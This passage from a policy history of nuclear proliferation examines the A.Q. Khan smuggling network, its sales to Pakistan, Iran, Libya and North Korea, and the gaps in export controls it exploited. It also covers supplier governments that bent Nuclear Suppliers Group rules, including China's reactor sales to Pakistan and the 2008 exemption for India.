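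Iraq tried to shape the record of its programme more deliberately than the other countries did. Until October 1991 it denied working on nuclear weapons, and it later claimed that Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had hidden documents and equipment without the government's knowledge. Seven years after the war, it still could not give the IAEA a verifiable explanation of the motives for that concealment (IAEA 1998).

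Inspectors could check many of Iraq's claims against an almost complete set of the programme's 1,572 technical reports. No outsider has had comparable records for India, Argentina or Brazil. South Africa let inspectors examine its plants and production records, but it had destroyed many of its documents on the weapons before it revealed that it had built them.

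## What investigations of smuggling networks found

Police, prosecutors and IAEA inspectors have reconstructed Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network in unusual detail, using invoices, shipping papers and the accounts of former partners. Khan built the network in the 1970s to buy centrifuge parts for Pakistan. He and many of the same suppliers later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and they were still filling Libya's order when Italian authorities searched a German-owned ship in October 2003.

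### What Khan took from Urenco

Khan, a metallurgist, worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he gained access to classified centrifuge designs, and haste seems to have been one reason. Nuclear Engineering International cites a veteran of the programme who said that the Dutch partner was in a hurry to set up a German machine and gave Khan a lot of data on it.

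A. Q. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 with copies of centrifuge designs and good contacts among European suppliers. Export controls had no bearing on the theft itself, because copying a drawing at work does not involve a licence application.

Dutch officials learned more about what Khan had obtained than they disclosed at the time. A government team, the Bos working group, wrote the *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979), but the ministries did not publish it until December 2005. Officials had noted in July 1979 that Khan had obtained parts of a newer Dutch design still under development. The version of the report that parliament received did not mention this, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the country's nuclear history. Specialists still disagree about how much of that design reached Pakistan. Some saw its features in the machine that Khan later sold, according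 to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, while others identified the same machine with an early German model.

The Dutch also kept the matter from their British and West German partners in Urenco. In a Commons debate in December 1979, a British MP asked why they had done so for four years (Hansard, 1979). Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not have extradited him.

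### Buying for Pakistan

Pakistan made its purchases through agents at its embassies. A British paper summarised in the US State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978) called these purchases "piecemeal". Several governments had to combine their information to see that the purchases added up to a centrifuge plant.

Khan relied on people he already knew. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, dealt with him from the 1970s. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, had been his friend at university in Delft. Slebos told a Dutch court in 1985 that Khan had approached him in 1977 about a laboratory to enrich fuel for a reactor in Karachi, and that he had supplied the project regularly since then (Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*). The Karachi reactor ran on unenriched uranium, so anyone who checked this explanation should have been suspicious.

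British officials thought Pakistan could make its own inverters partly because it already owned similar ones from an earlier contract and had engineers trained to repair them, according to the summary of *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023). Stopping a repeat order therefore achieved much less than stopping the first one would have.

Governments that knew about the purchases did not always act or tell others. Britain and the United States kept India out of their campaign against Pakistan's suppliers, although Indian officials had better intelligence on the Pakistani programme (The Hindu's *U.S. and Britain tried to prevent Pak. from going nuclear* (2011)). In 1984 American officials doubted that Turkey would do anything about its weak export rules on inverters (the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*).

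American agents caught some buyers in the United States. They stopped one man trying to smuggle nuclear triggers out of Houston, and in 1987 they arrested Arshed Pervez for illegal nuclear purchasing. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) shows that American officials believed the purchasing network had the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". But Pakistan was the main route for American aid to Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration put that war ahead of enforcement.

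Pakistan enriched enough uranium for several weapons and tested nuclear devices in 1998. Smuggled goods do not fully explain this, because China had also helped Pakistan's government directly. Still, Pakistan's centrifuges were based on stolen European designs and depended heavily on European goods.

### Selling to Iran, North Korea and others

Khan and his suppliers could resell their knowledge, contacts and surplus equipment. Iran told the IAEA that it began a centrifuge programme in 1985 and obtained drawings through a foreign intermediary in about 1987. It later acquired about 2,000 components, and it bought machine tools and other equipment from Europe, especially Germany and Switzerland.

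Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, became Khan's main organiser of shipments and payments. The two had met when Tahir was selling air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. According to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he had arranged to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran, and that the Iranians had paid about $3 million in cash.

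Evidence on the North Korean sale is thinner. According to a CIA report described in Nuclear Engineering International, the network supplied North Korea with centrifuges, uranium gas and perhaps warhead designs in the late 1990s. Khan reportedly admitted sending a few assembled machines, drawings, and a list of the equipment needed to make thousands more.

Wood and colleagues recount that Iraq turned down an offer from Khan because it feared a sting operation. Albright and Rietz write in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the network also tried to supply South Africa and that some of its members supplied India, whose nuclear test had prompted Pakistan's programme. Those members, at least, evidently cared more about money than about Pakistan's cause.

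It remains disputed whether Khan was smuggling or selling with his government's approval. He confessed in February 2004 and received a pardon, then claimed in 2008 that Pakistan's leaders had known everything and had made him a scapegoat. Albright and Rietz reject this, concluding that he acted without government authority in his dealings with Iran and Libya and went beyond what the government had approved with North Korea. Pakistan never let the IAEA or foreign investigators question him, so its role in the exports is much harder to judge than its role in the imports.

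### Libya's order

Libya renounced its programme in December 2003 and then gave inspectors an account of it. The IAEA spent nearly five years checking that account and reported the results in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008).

Khan first offered centrifuge technology to a Libyan official in January 1984. Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use it. It agreed to buy in 1991 but was disappointed with the documents it paid for, and UN sanctions the following year blocked delivery of much of the rest. The undelivered equipment stayed in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and received some.

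Libya returned to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type and most of the parts for another 200. It had successfully tested a single centrifuge by October 2000, and then began installing connected groups of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. It had not finished any of the groups when it packed everything up in April 2002 to move it for security reasons.

By then Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, with the pipes, pumps and electrical equipment to run them. No one company could fill such an order, so the network subcontracted it. The IAEA lists 13 countries connected to the trade through the goods or their makers, including Germany, Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

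Tahir had parts made at Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. Urs Tinner, Friedrich's son, worked there as a consultant. The staff believed they were making components for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Tinner took back each drawing once the part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and nobody found this odd. The factory sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003.

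### The BBC China

On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities searched the ship BBC China at the port of Taranto and removed five containers bound for Libya. The containers held about 25,000 centrifuge parts in boxes with the Malaysian company's logo (Taipei Times (2008)). Eleven weeks later Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme. Its secret talks with the United States and Britain had begun before the search, so the seizure alone cannot explain the decision.

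The discovery came from intelligence work. The Tinners had turned on Khan, and on 18 June 2003 they signed a contract with a CIA front company that paid them a million dollars. In November, CIA and MI6 officers told the Malaysian police about Tahir, Khan and the factory. The extent of the Tinners' contribution is uncertain because they refused to give details in court. The Swiss judges thought they had cooperated mainly for money and out of fear of the consequences.

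The search was based on good intelligence but still missed another container of parts from the same ship. That container reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004). Tahir claimed that a Turkish consignment on the same voyage also got through and that he sent another through Dubai two weeks after the seizure.

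### Why export controls missed the trade

Many of the goods were not on any control list. The Malaysian factory made its parts from 300 tonnes of aluminium, which a German company's subsidiary in Singapore supplied without needing a licence. Some suppliers probably did not know what their goods were for, since similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment. When Malaysian nuclear experts looked at photographs of the seized parts, they could not say with confidence that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

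The police cited this to excuse the factory, but the parts could still fall under the suppliers' rules. The Trigger List covers components designed for centrifuges, including several of the kinds on the ship. An exporter in an NSG country who knew their purpose would have needed a licence. Malaysia, however, was not an NSG member and did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

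Selling through Dubai also made it harder to trace where goods were going. The factory's papers showed sales to trading companies there, and the police found no mention of Libya in them. An exporting government could see a sale to a busy commercial port, but the United Arab Emirates had little legal basis for asking where the goods were going next. It did not adopt a law on such exports and re-exports until 2007.

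Part of the problem lay inside the supplier groups, since eight of the 13 countries on the IAEA's list belonged to the NSG by 2003. Some of their companies made goods that no control list covered, some thought they were serving ordinary customers, and some broke the law. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (August 2004) found that nearly all of Libya's nuclear equipment came from abroad, often through private intermediaries. The network's most useful members arranged deals so that governments received either no export license application or one that looked harmless.

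### Light penalties

Slebos's case shows that a conviction could change little. A Dutch court sentenced him to a year in prison in 1985, but an appeals court reduced this to a suspended term because prosecutors had not proved that he intended his exports for nuclear use. Two decades later, he was back in court for further exports to Pakistan (Stop Wapenhandel's *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export policies* (2009)).

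| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Henk Slebos, Netherlands | Supplied Pakistan | 1986: six months suspended and a fine. 2009: 18 months, six of them suspended, and €135,000 in fines |
| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Supplied equipment for Libya's planned enrichment plant | 2008: five and a half years, of which he served about two, including custody before trial |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, South Africa | Worked with Lerch on that equipment | Terms of up to 18 years, reduced in practice to five years, mostly under house arrest |
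| Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner, Switzerland | Made and supplied centrifuge parts | 2012: 50 months, 41 months and 24 months suspended; the sons had already served their time |
| B.S.A. Tahir, Malaysia | Organised shipments and payments | About four years in detention without charge |
| A.Q. Khan, Pakistan | Provided the technology | Pardon, then several years of house arrest |

The Tinners' prison sentences come from The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012), though Albright and Rietz report a shorter one for Marco Tinner. Most of the other outcomes come from Albright and Rietz, who count more than 50 key people in the network. Most of those people never faced trial.

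Prosecutors had to prove what a supplier knew, but the evidence was scattered across several countries. In Germany, Lerch's lawyers had a right to cross-examine Tahir, but Malaysia would not let him travel, and his written testimony was inadmissible (Time). South Africa refused to send two other associates, and British and American intelligence were reluctant to share their information. The court could not establish that Lerch had knowingly helped a Libyan weapons programme (Arms Control Today, *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*). He pleaded guilty to illegal exports.

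Switzerland nearly lost its case for a different reason. The United States spent four years trying to stop the investigation of the Tinners, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011), whose contributors had interviewed participants and seen unpublished documents. Under that pressure, the Swiss government secretly destroyed about 900,000 computer files. Copies survived elsewhere, and prosecutors rebuilt enough of the case to obtain guilty pleas. The United States intervened because a trial would have exposed the CIA's methods and agents. The CIA's operation had broken the network, but the effort to keep it secret made the network's members harder to punish.

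Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, argue that the convictions will deter others, but their own evidence makes this hard to accept. The Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, most of it from Tahir, and the judges suspected them of hiding some of the money.

### Three customers of the same network

Libya spent heavily but never enriched any uranium. In January 2004 inspectors found the parts for its advanced centrifuges still in unopened boxes. The parts were not enough to build even one complete centrifuge, because the network had not delivered the rotors, which are the hardest parts to make. Libya had also bought a workshop to make its own components, but it did so too late and had too few skilled people to use it.

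Iran started with similar technology. An IAEA report, summarised by the Acronym Institute, described what the two countries had acquired as "very similar" and largely from the same foreign sources. But Iran's engineers spent more than fifteen years learning to build and test centrifuges. Between 1997 and 2002 they worked at the Kalaye Electric Company near Tehran, then moved to a much larger plant at Natanz, which an opposition group exposed in August 2002. In April 2006 Iran began testing a complete group of 164 centrifuges. It later made thousands itself and developed better models.

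Since the same sellers were evading the same controls, most of the difference between Libya and Iran must come from what each could do with what it bought. Iran still needed some imports. In 2016, an American court sentenced a Chinese businessman to nine years in prison for supplying Iran with more than a thousand American pressure sensors suitable for centrifuge plants, most of which had arrived by the time investigators caught him.

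North Korea moved to home production too, but outsiders know far less about how. Americans had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but as late as July 2008 nobody had produced evidence of an enrichment plant, according to Wood and colleagues. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon that appeared to be complete. This immediately raised questions about Khan's contribution, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*.

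No inspector has examined North Korea's centrifuges, but analysts have since inferred that the country makes important parts for them itself. They base this on its technical publications, on photographs in its state media, and on foreign governments detecting fewer attempts to buy such parts. Fewer detections could also mean that North Korea's buyers have become better at avoiding detection.

### Iran's programme in 2026

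Inspectors have not had regular access to Iran's enrichment programme since Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. Iran passed a law that July suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September it agreed to new inspection arrangements with the agency in Cairo and allowed visits to several undamaged sites, but it cancelled the agreement in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the heavy fighting died down in April.

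The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 found that inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of Iran's highly enriched uranium (enriched to as much as 60%) or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the work needed to reach that level is already done at 60%. Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in September. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

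Iran has an enrichment plant that the IAEA has never inspected. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency has not confirmed its location (Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*).

Iran maintains that it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. The Iranian news outlet Tabnak (2026), which published the text of the report, stresses that an inability to verify the material does not prove that Iran has diverted it. That is correct, and the IAEA claims only that it cannot rule diversion out.

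Home production makes the gap worse because centrifuges made in Iran, unlike imported ones, leave no foreign sales records that somebody might trace. Inspectors have also lacked a reliable count of Iran's centrifuges since February 2021, when Iran ended their monitoring of the workshops.

### What governments did in response

In May 2003, before the BBC China sailed, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its participants, now more than a hundred, promise to stop and search suspicious shipments where existing law allows, share intelligence and train together. The initiative has no headquarters and creates no new right to board ships. American officials often cited the BBC China seizure as its first great success, but other officials said the operation had begun separately. If so, the seizure shows that this kind of cooperation can work, but provides little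 evidence about whether the initiative made it more common.

Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004 and was aimed more directly at the gaps Khan had used. Besides export controls, it requires every state to outlaw private trade in weapons of mass destruction and to control transit and re-export. Malaysia and the Emirates later passed such laws. Wood and colleagues called the resolution important but "neither perfect nor easily implemented", especially in poor countries. The Security Council committee that follows up on it asks governments what laws they have but does not count the shipments they stop.

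The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran buy listed nuclear and dual-use goods openly if a working group of the deal's members reviewed each sale and the Security Council approved it. This procurement channel gave honest suppliers a legal route and made any purchase outside it suspicious in itself. It handled only a few dozen proposals. The United States left the deal in 2018, and its sanctions deterred companies that might otherwise have applied. The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 closed the channel and led Iran to halt the Cairo agreement, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports.

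Public evidence doesn't show whether governments caught more smuggling as a result. Seizures and prosecutions have continued, and the man who sold the pressure sensors was sentenced to nine years, much more than any Khan associate served. But participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative publish no running count of interceptions, so earlier and later rates can't be compared. In 2015, a UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran noted that governments were reporting few new violations. It suggested that Iran might be buying less, or that governments might be keeping quiet to protect the nuclear negotiations. A similar panel monitored North Korea's purchases until 2024, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

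### What the controls cost the buyers

Export controls did not stop the smuggling of nuclear technology. Pakistan built nuclear weapons, Iran and North Korea built enrichment plants, and licensing officers had not worked out what Libya was buying by the time it gave up its programme.

The controls did make the goods worse and less dependable. A buyer in an illegal market cannot sue, inspect the factory or easily switch to a competitor. Libya asked the network for about 20 tonnes of uranium gas and received about two. A separate supplier sold Libya a uranium-processing plant without assembly instructions. If Tahir's account is right, Libya also paid in advance for pipes that Lerch never delivered. Iran paid for secondhand centrifuges that still carried traces of Pakistani uranium. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in 2007 that someone had tampered with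 imported power supplies and that their failure had destroyed 50 centrifuges.

It is harder to show that buyers paid more, because there was no legal market in centrifuges to set a normal price. Libya complained that its documents were not worth the money, but that is only its own opinion. Export controls also should not get all the credit for Libya's troubles. Its engineers might have struggled even with perfect equipment, and the 1992 sanctions that held up its earlier order were a response to the bombing of airliners, not to its nuclear purchases.

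Smuggling also left traces that a home-made programme would not have. Suppliers kept invoices, quarrelled over money and could change sides. The Tinners started working for the CIA when Tahir was slow to pay them. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on Libyan equipment, compared them with samples from Pakistani parts in 2005, and confirmed that the contamination had come from abroad. The discovery was also relevant to Iran's claim that particles there had arrived on imported machines (Los Angeles Times (2004)). These traces were probably the greatest benefit to intelligence services of forcing buyers into a black market, although the services took more than two decades to break up the network.

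### Only the networks that came to light

All this evidence comes from people who were caught or who confessed. A network that supplied one careful customer and then dissolved would not appear in court files. Khan's network was large, served several governments and lasted for decades, which gave investigators many chances to find it, so it may be unrepresentative of smaller ones. Court files also omit cases in which suppliers quietly refused to sell, as do histories of weapons programmes.

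Even the record of the Khan network is incomplete. Libya cooperated fully from December 2003, yet the history it gave the IAEA that month left out its dealings with Khan before 1995. Inspectors learned of them in 2007 from members of the network. In its conclusions, the agency calls many of Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a claim but no credible information against it.

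Tahir's account calls for more caution because he gave it to police who could detain him without trial and who were also clearing a Malaysian company of blame. He dated Libya's first approach to Khan to 1997, but the IAEA later established that a meeting had taken place in 1984.

Nobody knows how many copies of the designs exist. Members of the network kept centrifuge and weapon drawings in electronic form, and some of the weapon documents the IAEA found were more up to date than a related document in Iran. Inspectors could ship Libya's centrifuges to the United States and count them there, but they had no comparable way to recover the files.

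## Supplier governments that broke, bent or stayed outside the rules

Governments have given each other things that smugglers could not get. In the early 1980s, while A.Q. Khan's agents were buying centrifuge parts in Europe, China appears to have given Pakistan a tested weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. China had not joined the NPT or either supplier group, so it broke none of their rules. NSG members have since sold nuclear goods to India and Pakistan, neither of which has the full-scope safeguards that the NSG requires. Some sellers claimed an exception or relied on an old agreement, and in 2008 the whole group waived the requirement for India.

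| Supplier and buyer | What it supplied | Rules on the supplier at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China, 1950s to 1960 | Training and equipment for an enrichment plant | None |
| France to Israel, late 1950s to mid-1960s | A reactor and a reprocessing plant | None |
| China to Pakistan, early 1980s | Reportedly a weapon design and highly enriched uranium | None, as it was outside the NPT and both groups |
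| North Korea to Syria, until 2007 | A reactor | The NPT, until it announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Russia to India, 2001 and 2006 | Fuel for Tarapur | NSG rules; it claimed the safety exception |
| China to Pakistan, since 2010 | Power reactors | NSG rules; it claimed an earlier agreement |
| NSG members to India, since 2008 | Uranium, fuel and reactors | NSG rules, with an exemption |

### Before the rules existed

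The Soviet Union agreed in October 1957 to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make its own. Soviet specialists were already training Chinese scientists and helping to set up a uranium industry, which came to include a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then reconsidered, and in June 1959 his government told China that it would not send the bomb. In August 1960, as relations between the two governments worsened, it recalled its specialists. China kept the knowledge they had passed on and the equipment that had already reached Lanzhou. It finished the plant by itself and exploded a uranium bomb in October 1964.

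France began helping Israel after the Suez crisis of 1956, when the two countries fought Egypt together and then withdrew under American and Soviet pressure. In 1957 it agreed to supply a large research reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and French companies also built an underground reprocessing plant there. President Charles de Gaulle tried to end the arrangement in 1960, but settled for a compromise that let the companies finish their contracts. Norway sold Israel heavy water for the reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use and a right to inspect, which Norway used once.

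American intelligence noticed Israel's project at Dimona in 1958. President Kennedy later warned Israel that it could lose some American support if the United States could not confirm that the project was peaceful. Israel then allowed occasional one-day visits under its close control, but the visitors never saw the reprocessing plant. Israel probably had its first weapons by the war of June 1967.

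Neither supplier broke a rule or stopped because of one. No comparable case involving an NSG member has come to light since the group adopted its 1992 rules. The closest was a Russian plan to sell Iran a centrifuge plant. Russia's atomic energy minister agreed in January 1995 to negotiate the sale, but President Boris Yeltsin dropped the idea that May after President Bill Clinton objected. Iran had full-scope safeguards, so the sale would have met the NSG's main condition. Only the promise of restraint and the Non-Proliferation Principle counted against the sale, and they were not enough to stop it without American pressure.

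### China's help to Pakistan's weapons programme

The evidence for the Chinese transfers is uneven. A declassified State Department paper from June 1983 concluded that China had helped Pakistan to produce fissile material and possibly to design a weapon. In early 2004 inspectors found weapon documents in Libya, some of them in Chinese, which supports the claim that China supplied a weapon design. The claim that it supplied uranium depends mainly on Khan's written account, which The Washington Post reported in 2009. Khan was angry that Pakistan's government had made him take the blame for his network, so he had a motive to show that states had traded in the same goods. China denies having helped Pakistan to build weapons.

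According to Khan, Pakistan helped China with centrifuges as part of the exchange. If so, both sides got something they could not have bought openly. China also lost control of the design it had shared with Pakistan when Khan's network copied it for Libya.

China joined the NPT in 1992. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. The United States considered sanctions, and Chinese officials said their government had not known about the sale. In May 1996 China promised not to help any nuclear plant outside safeguards, and the United States imposed no penalty. China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the NSG in 2004.

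### The reactors China sold after joining the NSG

China has kept building power reactors in Pakistan since it joined the NSG in 2004, although Pakistan does not meet the NSG's condition that all of a buyer's nuclear plants be under IAEA safeguards. The reactors are all safeguarded, but Pakistan's weapons plants are not. China had built one reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, under a 1991 contract, and it signed a contract for a second in May 2004, just before it joined the group. Its plan to build two more at Chashma became public in 2010, and it later added two larger reactors near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022. Work on a fifth Chashma reactor began at the end of 2024.

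Beijing says the later sales fall under a long-term cooperation agreement it made with Pakistan before joining the NSG. The rules provide some basis for this, since the full-scope condition exempted earlier "agreements or contracts", as NTI puts it, and the NSG has generally allowed new members to honour earlier commitments. China adds that the reactors are for electricity and open to inspectors. China is also right that the text of the NPT requires safeguards only on the exported goods.

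American officials answered that China had told the group in 2004 which projects it meant to continue. They said the list included the second Chashma reactor and fuel for existing plants, but no third or fourth reactor. On that view, China needed the group to grant an exemption for those two reactors, as it had for India.

The objection is the stronger argument, because if a general promise of cooperation could cover reactors that nobody had yet ordered, a new member could keep selling to an old customer indefinitely, and the condition would mean very little. But outsiders cannot establish what China declared, because neither the declaration nor the agreement with Pakistan is public. The NSG has never ruled on the question, and it could not rule against China without China's consent. In May 2010, as reports of the new sales spread, China's foreign ministry described the country's nuclear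 export controls as "stringent".

China's reactor sales did little directly for Pakistan's arsenal, since Pakistan makes its weapons plutonium in separate reactors at Khushab that no inspector visits. The sales mainly damaged the rule that a buyer must accept full-scope safeguards. Suppliers had spent almost twenty years trying to make those safeguards a condition of reactor sales, and Pakistan got six Chinese reactors without accepting them.

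### Russian fuel for Tarapur

In 2000 Russia agreed to become the fourth country to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, citing a different exception, which covers the safe operation of existing plants. Nearly all the other NSG members told Russia that the shipment did not qualify, since an operator who runs out of fuel can shut a reactor down safely. Russia delivered the fuel in 2001 anyway.

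In 2004 Russia turned down an Indian request for more nuclear fuel, saying that NSG rules prevented the sale. Two years later it cited safety again and sent another shipment. The United States was poorly placed to object because it was by then seeking a general exemption for India, though it did suggest that Russia wait for the exemption.

The exception was narrowly worded, but in practice the exporter decided whether it applied. But Russia refused the next request, so the other members' complaints may have had some effect.

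### North Korea's reactor in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American intelligence officials said it had housed an almost finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build, similar to the one that produced plutonium at Yongbyon. They released photographs from inside the building. Syria said it was a disused military site, demolished what remained and built a new structure there. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008.

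The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency was less certain about North Korea's role, for which most of the evidence came from American and Israeli intelligence. Syria began to cooperate after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in 2025 the agency reported uranium particles in samples from one of three sites it suspected were linked to the reactor.

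Syria belonged to the NPT and had full-scope safeguards, so an NSG member could have sold it an inspected reactor under the ordinary conditions. But Syria wanted a secret reactor, which only a government outside the system would have supplied. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, though the treaty's members still do not agree on its status (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026). Nobody has established what Syria paid for the reactor.

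### How India got its exemption

The Indian exemption began with an agreement in July 2005, when President George W. Bush told India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that he would try to open civil nuclear trade with India. American law and the NSG's 1992 rule both stood in the way, because India had tested weapons in 1998 and did not intend to accept inspection of its whole programme.

India offered several undertakings in return, which Qazi, in *The NSG Guidelines*, lists in a Pakistani critique of the deal:

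- separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones;
- sign an Additional Protocol with the IAEA;
- support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing;
- strengthen its export controls and follow the NSG guidelines;
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests;
- work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

The separation plan classed 14 of India's 22 power reactors, built or under construction, as civilian. India promised to place all 14 under safeguards by 2014. It kept the other eight, and its programme of plutonium-fuelled "breeder" reactors, available for military use.

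The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for India's civilian plants on 1 August 2008. Three weeks later the NSG met in Vienna to consider an American draft of the exemption, and failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted a condition ending trade if India tested another weapon, and a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

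The group met again on 4 September. American officials, including the president and the secretary of state, telephoned the doubting governments. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise not to test, which the smaller countries could cite to justify agreeing. China also raised doubts late in the meeting but did not block the decision. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were the last of the six to give way, and the members adopted the exemption on 6 September.

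The final text let members supply India's inspected civilian plants without requiring full-scope safeguards. It referred to India's commitments and kept the existing restraint on enrichment and reprocessing exports. If India conducted a nuclear test, members could call a meeting, where any decision would again need consensus, but the trade would not end automatically. Several governments said they would treat a test as the end of the arrangement, but their statements did not bind the other members.

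Qazi argues that powerful states bypassed the consensus rule, although they formally followed it, since any of the 45 governments then in the group could have stopped the exemption. But consensus protects a small member only if it can withstand the pressure of being the last to object. Ireland had to weigh a principle about Indian reactors against its whole relationship with the United States. China could have withstood the pressure more easily, but preferred to let others object.

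### What the exemption gained and what it cost

Defenders of the exemption argued that India, which already had the bomb, would not have given it up even if suppliers had refused it fuel for another thirty years. The deal brought more Indian reactors under permanent inspection and committed India to the suppliers' rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported it for much the same reasons. Defenders also pointed out that India, unlike Pakistan and China, had no record of passing weapons technology to other countries. The Bush administration also wanted to build up India as a partner in Asia as China's power grew.

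India's civil programme benefited. It bought uranium from Russia, France, Kazakhstan and later Canada, and its reactors no longer had to run at half capacity for lack of fuel. American companies gained less than they had hoped. A 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, and by the end of 2025 no American company had started building a reactor in India.

Qazi exaggerates in claiming, about five years after the exemption, that India had not duly met any of its undertakings. By then India had signed an Additional Protocol, in 2009, was placing reactors under safeguards in stages, and had not tested. The protocol entered into force in 2014, the year India completed the list of 14 reactors. A better criticism is that India's protocol gives inspectors much less than the standard version does, and that India gave up nothing by making some of its other promises. It had no plans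 to export enrichment plants, and it could safely support a fissile material treaty because Pakistan has blocked negotiations on one since 2009.

Critics also warned that imported uranium would free India's scarce domestic supply for weapons. Their reasoning is sound, since a country that fuels its inspected reactors with imports can use its own ore elsewhere. But the effect is hard to see in the size of India's arsenal. By outside estimates, India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025, while Pakistan, which had no exemption, went from about 60 to about 170. India may still have built up a larger reserve of nuclear material than it otherwise would have, but outsiders cannot measure that reserve precisely.

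The NSG's waiver for India probably did its most lasting damage to the suppliers' case against everyone else. The 1992 rule made governments outside the NPT choose between nuclear trade and an uninspected programme, but India now has both. China's legal argument about Pakistan relies on an older agreement, not on the Indian precedent. The precedent still helped China politically, because the United States could no longer present full-scope safeguards as a rule that applied equally to everyone. Qazi makes a related complaint, that the NSG waived its rules for the state whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

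### India, Pakistan and the veto on membership

An exemption lets India buy nuclear goods from NSG members but gives it no vote on the group's rules, so India applied to join in May 2016. Pakistan applied the same month. China led a group of members that opposed India's admission at the Seoul plenary that June. A special meeting in Vienna in November discussed criteria for applicants outside the NPT but also failed to reach agreement.

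China's stated reasons have shifted. In 2016, by NTI's account, it called for a non-discriminatory way to admit states outside the NPT, which would have given Pakistan the same chance as India and might have let both in. In January 2019 it said that India must first sign the treaty, a position that keeps both countries out. India would have to disarm to join the treaty because it tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under it.

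China has an obvious strategic reason for its opposition, since India is its rival and Pakistan its partner. But the principle has some merit, and some members that have no quarrel with India have also asked for common criteria. Qazi fairly describes the dilemma: an exporter outside the group can sell as it likes, while one admitted on special terms weakens the standards that give the group its purpose. Either applicant, once admitted, could also use the consensus rule to keep the other out permanently.

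India has joined the other main export control groups. According to *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons in 2018. China belongs to none of those three. This suggests that China's veto, more than general doubt about India's export controls, has kept India out of the NSG.

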